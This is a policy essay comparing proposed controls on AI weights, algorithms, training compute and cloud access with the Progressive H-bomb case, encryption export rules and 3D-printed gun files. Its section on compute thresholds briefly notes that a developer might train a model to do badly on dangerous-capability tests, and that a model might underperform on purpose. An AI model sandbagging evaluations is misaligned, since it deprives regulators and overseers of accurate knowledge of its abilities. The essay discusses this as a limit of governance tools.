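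This argument is weak because it ignores how likely each outcome is, so a terrible enough worst case would justify almost any censorship. Warren himself didn't think the article would help an individual. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because the job takes a large, sophisticated industry and a team of talented scientists. He worried that a medium-sized country might save time by avoiding dead ends.

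The order lasted about six months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. The magazine argued that the secret was already out and asked Warren to lift the order, according to the later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The government classified Warren's reply and wouldn't let the defendants read it. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper published. The government gave up, an appeals court cancelled the order, and Morland's article appeared in November 1979.

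Warren noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, and took this as evidence that the information was hard to get. It could equally show that the industry needed to make the bomb was hard to build. In the decades since Morland's article came out, only two more countries, India and North Korea, have publicly claimed to have tested one, and many experts doubt India's claim.

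Simpler atomic bombs are a better test of secrecy because they need less industry. In the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public sources. They produced a credible design in about three years, but they had no plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Making either requires reactors or enrichment plants, which are expensive and hard to hide. International inspectors also track the material in most countries that have such plants.

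That is why controls on material have mattered more than secrecy about designs, though we can't know what would have happened without the secrecy. It may have delayed some governments by years, and Warren was right that a delay can be valuable in itself. But secrecy couldn't have protected anyone for long if the material had been as easy to get as the glass in Bostrom's story.

### Encryption code

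Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export controls, because its intelligence agencies wanted to read foreign messages. When Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, the State Department decided the program was a "defense article" and he needed a licence to export it, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Posting the code online counted as exporting it, since foreigners could download it.

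In June 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that gave ordinary people encryption strong enough to worry intelligence agencies. Copies soon spread abroad despite the export rules. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then, MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book. The rules didn't restrict printed books, so people could legally send it abroad, scan the pages and rebuild the program.

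The rules were much more effective against companies. American software firms couldn't risk ignoring them, and many sold deliberately weakened encryption abroad. Some web software still supported the weak version years after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make many browsers and websites use it. The policy therefore made many ordinary users less safe without keeping strong encryption from a determined individual.

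Bernstein sued, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher wrote for the majority that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Her main reason was that cryptographers read each other's source code, the form of a program that people write. She compared it to a mathematician's equations or an economist's graphs, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. She held that any licensing system for speech must decide quickly and allow a prompt appeal in which the censor has to prove the need for suppression. The dissenting judge thought that source code was a tool for building encryption machines, even if professors also used it in other ways.

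The case has no force as precedent, though people often cite it as having settled that code is speech. The court withdrew the opinion a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before that hearing took place. Bernstein's lawsuit was only part of the reason, as software companies had also been pressing for the change because foreign rivals already sold strong encryption.

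The Commerce Department now runs these controls, which generally don't cover openly published encryption source code or the free, ready-to-run programs made from it. Since 2021, publishers have had to notify the government only if their code uses non-standard cryptography. Companies that sell closed encryption products must still follow export rules.

### Gun files, kits and printers

In 2013, the Texas company Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a single-shot, 3D-printable plastic pistol. The State Department ordered the company to take the files down under arms export rules. People had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, and other websites kept them available.

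The company sued, and the federal government settled in 2018, agreeing to allow publication, change the rules, and pay about $40,000. Several states went to court and blocked the rule change. In 2020, the government moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's, though litigation delayed the move for gun files until 2021. The Commerce Department exempts published encryption code from its controls, but it still controls gun files posted online in a form ready for a 3D printer.

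Export rules don't stop one American from sending a gun design file to another. In November 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to send such a file to anyone except a licensed gun manufacturer. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts the years of dispute over this law. The dispute led to the most important recent ruling on code and free speech, in February 2026.

In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Cheryl Krause wrote for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers some code but not all of it. It does not cover code that only performs a function, with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Courts have to decide case by case, considering whether people can read the code, how they use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates. Krause rejected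 the argument that code deserves protection simply because someone could learn from it. Borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, she noted that robbing a bank might be an excellent way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a right to do it. She also cited rulings that treated aeronautical charts as products, more like a compass than a book.

The court ruled against Defense Distributed without deciding whether gun files are speech. The company's complaint listed many types of file but didn't explain what each one did or communicated, and the company had turned down a chance to add those details. It has petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more" (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026), and by early December the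 justices hadn't decided whether to take the case.

Other rules cover physical parts rather than design files. Many home-made guns are built from kits of nearly finished parts. In 2022, the federal firearms agency, ATF, issued a rule for kits that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun. Sellers must have a licence, check buyers' backgrounds, record sales and put serial numbers on the guns, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025 by seven votes to two. The majority found that the Gun Control Act of 1968 covers at least some kits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The rule may not cover kits that need special tools or expertise, and it does not cover a person who prints the regulated part at home without buying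 a kit.

New York and California want 3D printers to block gun parts. Under a New York law signed in May 2026, experts will write standards for software that compares each design with a library of gun parts and blocks close matches. Printers can't be required to use the software before 2029, and the state can postpone the requirement if the experts think it isn't feasible yet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026).

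California's law, signed in September, may never take effect. *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) reports that ASTM International, a private standards body, must first publish a suitable standard, and the state must then find the technology feasible. The state has up to 24 months after that to issue its requirements, and the ban on selling printers without gun-blocking software begins a year later. Even if a standard were ready for the state's first check in July 2027, the ban might not begin until mid-2030. If no standard appears by July 2029, the state can stop checking for one.

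The technology also has a problem with accuracy. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* points out that tubes, brackets and levers can look like gun parts. Someone who alters a gun design might also get it past a database. The Los Angeles Times quotes an industry estimate of more than three million 3D printers worldwide. If each ran 100 jobs a year and the software wrongly blocked one job in a thousand, it would wrongly block 300,000 jobs a year. The California law also exempts printers that people already own.

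Colorado's new law instead punishes people who knowingly print working guns or parts, but not people who only possess the files, according to Thubron, in *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*. British police have used a similar approach. *Daring AM* reports that a woman in Lincoln received more than eight years in prison after officers found parts for two printed guns in her home, one of which needed only one more piece to work. The police could act before she finished either gun, but only because they had found her.

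### What the gun figures show

In 2017, US police reported to federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in connection with crimes. In 2023, they reported nearly 27,500, about 17 times as many. This is good evidence that home-made guns have become a serious problem for the police, although some of the increase may come from police forces getting better at recognising and reporting them.

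The total number of guns recovered is poor evidence about any particular control. The Justice Department's report, which the Los Angeles Times cites, didn't separate printed guns from guns made from kits, so nobody can use it to judge the restrictions on files. It also can't show whether the kit rule worked, because the rule took effect in August 2022 and guns recovered in 2023 could be several years old. The total might also have been higher without the rule.

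Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group, counts printed guns separately and reports that police recoveries in 20 cities rose by nearly 1,000 per cent in five years. That percentage is hard to interpret without the starting figure, since a rise from 3 guns to 33 is the same growth as a rise from 300 to 3,300. Printers also became cheaper and more common over the period, so it's unclear from the rise whether laws against sharing the files had any effect.

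Researchers could get better evidence by comparing American states, as Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg did for cold medicines. About a third of states have some restriction on home-made guns, introduced at different times. Researchers would need a count of printed guns, though, and would have to allow for guns and files crossing state borders.

### AI algorithms and free speech

Researchers usually publish an algorithm for training AI as a paper, with source code that other researchers read and discuss. Bernstein wanted to publish similar material. If a law required researchers to get a licence before publishing, the government would face the same heavy presumption against prior restraint, and would probably have to show something like the grave and immediate harm that Warren found. Such harm would be hard to show for an algorithm that nobody has yet used to cause a disaster.

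The born-secret rule wouldn't help, because it covers only nuclear information. Congress could pass a similar law for AI. Mark and Scher (2025) examine this proposal, along with licences for models, in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* and find that the Constitution significantly limits what the government could do. *The Progressive* would be a weak precedent for such a law, because the case ended before an appeals court ruled on Warren's decision. A government would have more freedom to classify its own research or to set secrecy terms for work it funds.

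A separate dispute is whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that people have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and shape a model's guardrails. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a model has no intentions, so its outputs aren't speech and users can't claim a right to receive them. Courts haven't settled this. If Barthold is right, a ban on releasing weights becomes harder to defend, because the weights reflect the developer's choices and are used to produce the outputs.

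### Whether weights are speech

The case for First Amendment protection is weaker for weights than for source code. A person learns nothing directly from reading billions of numbers, and almost everybody who downloads weights does so to run the model. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Several of Krause's factors also weaken the case for protecting them.

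But an AI developer could offer the evidence that Defense Distributed left out. Researchers study weights to learn how models represent ideas, and they share modified versions with one another. Fletcher relied on similar scientific uses. Krause's test also depends on which use of the code a law restricts, and a public release serves researchers and everyone else at once. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reads her ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protection if they can persuade judges that their code is expressive.

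Even if the First Amendment covers weights, a restriction might survive. Two other appeals courts, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), treated code as speech but applied intermediate scrutiny to the laws. Under that standard, a law must serve an important purpose other than suppressing ideas and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. The *Corley* court upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs because the ban was aimed at what the software did. Under the same reasoning, a narrow ban on releasing weights with a proven dangerous ability would have a fair chance. A ban on all open models would be much harder to defend. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) warned the government that it might have to tailor its policies on open models for this reason.

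A narrow ban on model weights would be hard to write, though. Krause rejected the complaint that New Jersey's law was too vague, because whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact. But a general-purpose model can help with thousands of tasks, and how much it helps depends on the user's questions, the software connected to it, and any fine-tuning. A law against weights that "may be used" for harm would cover nearly every model. Legislators would have to choose a test of ability and a cutoff score, and developers would need to know the result before release.

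### Where the comparison fails

An AI model does the work itself, so the user doesn't need to understand the model or know how to do the task. A bomb design only describes a bomb, and a gun file directs a machine that makes a gun. Encryption code is the closest of the older cases, since PGP also does its job on an ordinary computer. But PGP does one thing, and the government worried that its agencies would be unable to read some messages. A capable enough model might write malicious software or help plan an attack, as well as do a great deal of useful work.

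| Information | Could one person recreate it without a copy? | What else does a person need to use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb design | the main ideas, as Morland did | fissile material and a large industry |
| Encryption program | yes, with enough skill | any computer |
| Gun file | yes, with enough skill | a printer, materials and ammunition |
| Weights of a strong AI model | no, training costs far too much | a gaming card for small models, rented chips for large ones |

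Weights are harder to reconstruct than the older secrets, as the middle column shows. Morland could work out the idea of the hydrogen bomb from scattered sources, but nobody could work out a model's weights by reading about it. Others can get a comparable model only if someone steals the weights, the company releases them, or another developer spends millions of dollars training something similar. Secrecy can therefore be quite effective for a closed model if the company guards its computers well, but it protects the public only until an open model catches up, which has recently taken several months.

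Like the Liberator files, a model's weights are hard to restrict once a company has published them, because other people then have copies. Defense Distributed now screens its customers and refuses those in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence, but it can't do anything about the copies other people have been sharing since 2013. An American ban would stop large American companies from releasing new models openly, much as the encryption rules constrained software firms, but it wouldn't bind Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

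Algorithms are harder to control than weights. They are short enough to fit in a paper, other researchers can rediscover them, and American law protects their publication more strongly than it is likely to protect the publication of weights. If Byrnes is right that an undiscovered algorithm could run a human-level system on one gaming card, that algorithm would be the most important thing to keep from spreading and one of the hardest to control. A proposed AI treaty would restrict some of the research that might lead to it. In the United States, those restrictions would raise the questions that *The Progressive* case left unanswered.

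## Legal thresholds on training compute

Testing what a model can do is slow, and experts often dispute the results. Most lawmakers who regulate highly capable AI models have therefore started from the FLOP used to train them, which is easier to measure. A developer whose model exceeds a set total takes on duties such as testing it for dangers and reporting serious incidents. None of the laws in this section forbids anyone from training a model.

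### Whom the laws reach

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest thresholds in force. Under its main rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable, and a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk.

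Providers of ordinary general-purpose models have lighter duties, mostly on documentation and copyright. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10²³ FLOP of training compute as an indicative threshold for counting a model as general-purpose, if it can generate language, images or video. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes this as roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Freshfields. A versatile model below the threshold may still count as general-purpose, while one that only transcribes speech doesn't, even if it is above the threshold.

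People who modify someone else's model become providers only if they change it significantly. As a guide, the Commission treats a modification as significant if it used more than a third of the original training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that modifiers who can't know the original figure may use a third of the legal threshold instead. Someone who significantly modifies a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties attached to such models, while other modifiers are responsible only for their own changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

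A Commission spokesperson said in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". This is sensible for most businesses, but compute is a particularly poor guide to the risk of a modification. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, so someone could remove a model's refusals and stay far below the one-third threshold.

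American states have set their thresholds higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, counting later fine-tuning. They must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same compute and revenue figures and applies from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also combines a compute test with a revenue test.

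The template for these laws was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required companies to report to the government any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, along with their measures to protect its weights and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

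A private person is far below all of these lines. At the rate calculated earlier, an RTX 5090 would need this long to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk:

10²⁵ ÷ (2.6 × 10²¹ a year) ≈ 3,800 years

| Threshold | FLOP | Time on one RTX 5090 | Cost in rented H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, modifying an ordinary model of unknown compute | 3.3 × 10²² | 13 years | $70,000 |
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 38 years | $210,000 |
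| US order of 2023, biological model (revoked) | 10²³ | 38 years | $210,000 |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 3,800 years | $21 million |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | 38,000 years | $210 million |

The people who designed these thresholds meant to exclude individuals. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says one advantage of thresholds is that regulators can single out potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly recommends keeping controls on computing narrow to limit their effects on consumers. Even a proposed AI treaty that would cap training outright sets the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take one card about 380 years.

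### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that regulators can use training compute to decide which models to examine closely, even though it is at best a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute and risk are only loosely related: more compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk, but none of these steps is reliable.

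The main advantage of a compute threshold is that regulators can apply it before training begins. Large training runs cost millions of dollars, so developers plan them in detail and can estimate the FLOP in advance. A regulator can then ask for precautions during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. Tests of ability come too late for this because they can't be run until the model exists.

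Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ costs $70 million, a third of the prices in the table because they assume cheaper chips that spend less time idle. At either set of prices, any developer who exceeds the threshold can probably afford to comply. Outsiders such as cloud companies can also check how much compute a run used without seeing the model or the data.

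A developer also can't easily cheat a compute threshold by training with less compute, because with the same methods a smaller run produces a weaker model. But a developer might cheat a test of dangerous ability by training its model to do badly on it.

Other regulators use similar filters. The EU examines online platforms more closely once they have 45 million monthly users, although smaller platforms can also do harm. The filter should determine only which cases get a closer look. Heim and Koessler would let developers drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that a compute figure should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

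### The objections from efficiency

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She thinks they are too crude even as a filter. She argues that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

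Much of her evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But training compute also depends on the amount of training data, so comparing models by size alone makes the link between compute and ability look weaker than it is. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, Falcon took only about five times as much compute to train.

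A fivefold saving is still large, and Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, expects developers to keep looking for further savings. He argues in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that compute differs from most things regulators measure. American banks face stricter rules as they grow, but they still want to grow. Compute is a cost that every developer wants to cut, and a legal threshold gives them another reason to cut it.

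Heim and Koessler reply that better methods are ordinary progress rather than evasion, and that regulators can adjust the threshold as methods improve. Developers also do not appear to have held back since then to avoid the law. In mid-2024, only a handful of models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP. By April 2026, tens more were likely to pass it within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Leading companies have used their efficiency gains to build stronger models. Ball's argument fits smaller developers better, since they may be able to stay just under a threshold without giving up much.

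Most models that people run at home are under the EU's higher threshold. Alibaba says it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, which fits on one gaming graphics card when compressed, that comes to 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about two-thirds of the threshold.

### Reasoning time and distillation

A model can also become more capable after training, by reasoning at length before answering or by writing many answers and picking the best. Hooker cites an estimate that such methods improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would, yet they don't count towards a training threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this threatens the whole approach of using training thresholds, since someone could raise a model below the threshold to the level of those above it.

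Heim and Koessler expected such gains to be limited and unlikely to let a model skip several generations. They wrote this shortly before OpenAI released o1, and reasoning models have since made their view look too confident. But the gains do level off. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it. It suggests that lawmakers could add a second, lower training threshold for systems that use a lot of inference, though the law would then depend on how people use a model as well as how a company built it.

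Cost limits what one person can gain from using more computing per answer, because they pay for the extra computing every time. If an ordinary answer costs a cent, one that takes 10,000 times as much computing costs $100, so a $10,000 budget buys a hundred of them. That may be enough for someone who needs a few very good answers, but not for a long campaign.

A company could also use distillation to get around a threshold, by training a large teacher model above it and then distilling that into a small model that is nearly as capable but falls below it. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this is usually far less than the compute used to train the teacher. According to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the strategy may still fail in the EU because the Act also lets regulators classify a model by its benchmark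 results. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, before the later amendments, covered distilled models that cost over $5 million to train, but it would still have exempted a person distilling a model at home.

Hooker also complained that no law said exactly how to count FLOP, for example whether to count all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model or only those active at one time. The European Commission (2025) has since answered part of this complaint with an annex on what to count and how to estimate it, either from the hardware a developer used or from the model's design.

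### Small systems that do harm

Some harmful systems need so little computing that no plausible compute threshold would cover them. One was a simple program that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefit fraud, described in *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025). It used factors such as income and dual nationality, and wrongly flagged many minority or low-income families. Officials demanded money that these families didn't owe, some lost their children, and some people killed themselves.

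This is a strong argument against relying on compute thresholds alone, but their defenders don't propose that. Heim and Koessler say most AI regulation should not depend on compute, and the AI Act has separate rules for systems used in areas such as hiring and public benefits, whatever their size. Lowering the threshold to cover smaller programs would not help, since Puri found that harmful computing jobs overlap in size with many ordinary ones.

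Biology is the harder case for compute thresholds because even a small biological model might contribute to a catastrophe. Specialised biological models need about 100 times less compute than general ones, so the 2023 order gave them a lower threshold. At least one model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded that threshold by a factor of about six, but Hooker thought that it and others close to the threshold looked no riskier than earlier models. A general model with some biological training could have similar abilities and fall outside the order's definition. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for biological models, since data quality seems to matter more than compute and many laboratories could cross a low threshold.

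### A fixed threshold or a falling one

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and the compute needed to reproduce it halves every year. After ten years, a developer could reproduce it with about 10²³ FLOP, at a cost of about $200,000 in chip rental. A threshold still set at 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover that training run, which would use only about a thousandth as much compute.

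The government could instead lower the threshold each year as the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. The law would then apply to more and more people. The table shows when the threshold would fall to the amount of compute that different budgets can buy at today's rental prices, for two rates of efficiency improvement within the range discussed earlier. Cheaper chips would make every date earlier.

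| Who could reach the line | Budget for one training run | If required compute halves yearly | If it falls to a third yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-funded company | $10 million | 4.4 years | 2.8 years |
| A university research group | $1 million | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |
| A hobbyist | $10,000 | 14.4 years | 9.1 years |

Once a falling threshold reaches consumer hardware, it loses most of its usefulness. The people it covers can't afford a programme of safety tests, and there are too many of them for a regulator to supervise. Outside checks fail too, because no cloud company can count the FLOP used on a graphics card in someone's home. The law would depend on hobbyists reporting themselves, which the few dangerous ones would not do.

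Governments also have good reasons to raise a threshold. If regulators examine models of a certain size and find them harmless, they can stop examining models of that size. Society may also get better at defending itself. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the pace of efficiency gains as the fastest rate at which a threshold might need to fall, and think the right threshold could fall more slowly or even rise.

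In the EU, the political pressure is to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have asked for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supports revising it. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but in late July the threshold was still 10²⁵. The Act's terms are also a reason to raise it, because they require the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art and define high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

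A threshold that follows the frontier can catch a dangerous ability when it first appears, but it does little once the ability has spread. Ball objects that smaller developers will soon match whatever the regulated companies can do. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply to such critics, defends thresholds only as a way to notice new dangers and deliberately sets aside the long-term problem. Ball would also accept reporting requirements at the frontier, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much early notice is worth.

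Requiring companies to test models above a compute threshold could indirectly do a good deal to limit the dangerous abilities available to one person at home. The strongest models that individuals can run come from companies, and a company that has to test a large model may find a dangerous ability before it releases the weights or distils a smaller version. Testing doesn't provide this benefit if the company releases either model anyway.

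### Other ways to choose what to regulate

Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with one that moves. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including tests for the dangers they care about, and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. This would give them a predictable amount of work, and the threshold would never need manual updating. But a ranking shows only which models are the strongest that year. If half of all new models could help someone make a biological weapon, examining the top tenth would find at most a fifth of them. Somebody would also have to test every model to produce the ranking.

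Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, because researchers don't agree on how to calculate it. Their estimates differ too much for the measure to work in law. They range from threefold to 60-fold progress a year, so after three years the adjustment could be 27-fold or 216,000-fold.

Capability tests measure danger more directly than training compute does, but they are expensive. A model that fails a test might still have the ability, since a better prompt might bring it out or the model might be underperforming on purpose. Transformer argues that testing every new model would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on obviously harmless models. It favors using compute to decide which models developers must test, then using the results to decide what restrictions follow. This seems right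 for companies. Nobody would run such tests on a model that a hobbyist trained at home, but that model will nearly always be a version of one that a company could have tested.

A revenue test is simple to apply and hard to dodge, because companies want revenue. But it measures whether a developer can pay for compliance, which has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell would escape California's heavier duties even if it trained the most capable model in the world. The test also excludes private individuals, however capable their models become.

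Rules on how AI is used do apply to individuals. Hacking and fraud are crimes whatever software the criminal runs, and these laws don't have to be updated when models become more efficient. Van der Geest would go further and judge systems by what they decide and whom they affect, which would have covered the Dutch program. Such rules work well against institutions, which can be sued and inspected, and against people who fear prison. They are much less effective against someone who is willing to die or doesn't realise the system is dangerous, and after a catastrophe it is too late to prosecute anyone.

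## Checks on who uses rented chips and hosted models

A person can run a model on their own graphics card without telling anyone. But to rent data-centre chips or use a hosted model, they need an account with a company, which can ask who they are, keep records and cut them off. The company could act before any harm occurs, whereas criminal law usually applies afterwards.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what companies that rent out chips normally know about their customers.

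| What the company can see | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|
| name, billing address, payment card, internet address, device | often, with false details |
| type and number of chips, hours of use | hardly at all, because the bill depends on them |
| power use, traffic between machines | partly, but the work would probably run more slowly |
| how busy each chip and its memory are, which only some companies record | partly, but the work would probably run more slowly |
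| the customer's code, data and model | companies normally don't look |

A company that rents out chips can calculate the most compute a customer could have used for training from just the number of chips and the hours of use. For $10,000 of H100 time, the maximum is about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Traffic between machines helps the company tell large training runs from inference, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights.

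None of this shows what a model is for. Without inspecting the customer's code and data, the company can't tell whether someone is fine-tuning a model on poetry or on virus genomes. It also can't pick out one dangerous model and stop it, though it can easily close the whole account. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which uses protected hardware, will eventually let customers prove specific facts about their work without revealing the rest.

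### Reporting large customers

Banks have to know who their customers are and report suspicious ones. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for American companies that rent out chips. At the time, these companies did not have to verify their customers' identities. Under the proposal, a company would track how much computing each customer used in total. Before a customer reached a set threshold, the company would find out who owned and controlled that customer and what the computing was for. It would then report high-risk customers to the government.

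Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold at about the compute used to train GPT-4, roughly 4,200 times what $10,000 buys. They deliberately left out smaller projects. They accepted that some specialised models needing little compute already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons, but thought monitoring every model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

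Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply, but so did evasion, with some customers splitting their money into smaller amounts because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day. A developer might likewise split a large training project among several cloud companies, and competition law might prevent those companies from sharing information about their customers.

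A private person with $10,000 wouldn't need to split anything to stay under the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to include that person would extend the checks to many ordinary customers. Banks already check ordinary customers, but this is expensive. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

The US government took up part of the idea in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small. The companies would also have to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with malicious hacking. The proposal left the technical definition of such a model to the Secretary of Commerce, but President Biden's 2023 order had set a provisional threshold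 of 10²⁶ operations.

Companies told the bureau that they normally required an email address and a payment method to open an account. Some commenters doubted that identity checks would work, because skilled attackers would know how to get around them. The rule doesn't seem to have been finalized. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the order that the training reports were based on, though the identity checks were based on an earlier order.

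Later measures have focused on China. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to CM Trade Law (2026). It would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' use of American chips over the internet when that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The department already controls exports of the chips themselves. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, as ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports. A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

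Without waiting for Congress, the department issued a rule in November 2026 on chips sent to foreign data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will give such companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At $3 an hour each, $10,000 would rent that many for less than four and a half hours.

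| Measure | Customers covered | Size that triggers it | A private person with $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal | all | about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | far below |
| 2024 proposal, identity checks | foreign | any | covered if foreign |
| 2024 proposal, training reports | foreign | provisionally 10²⁶ FLOP | far below |
| Remote Access Security Act | foreign | none set, depends on the risk | covered only if foreign and judged a serious risk |
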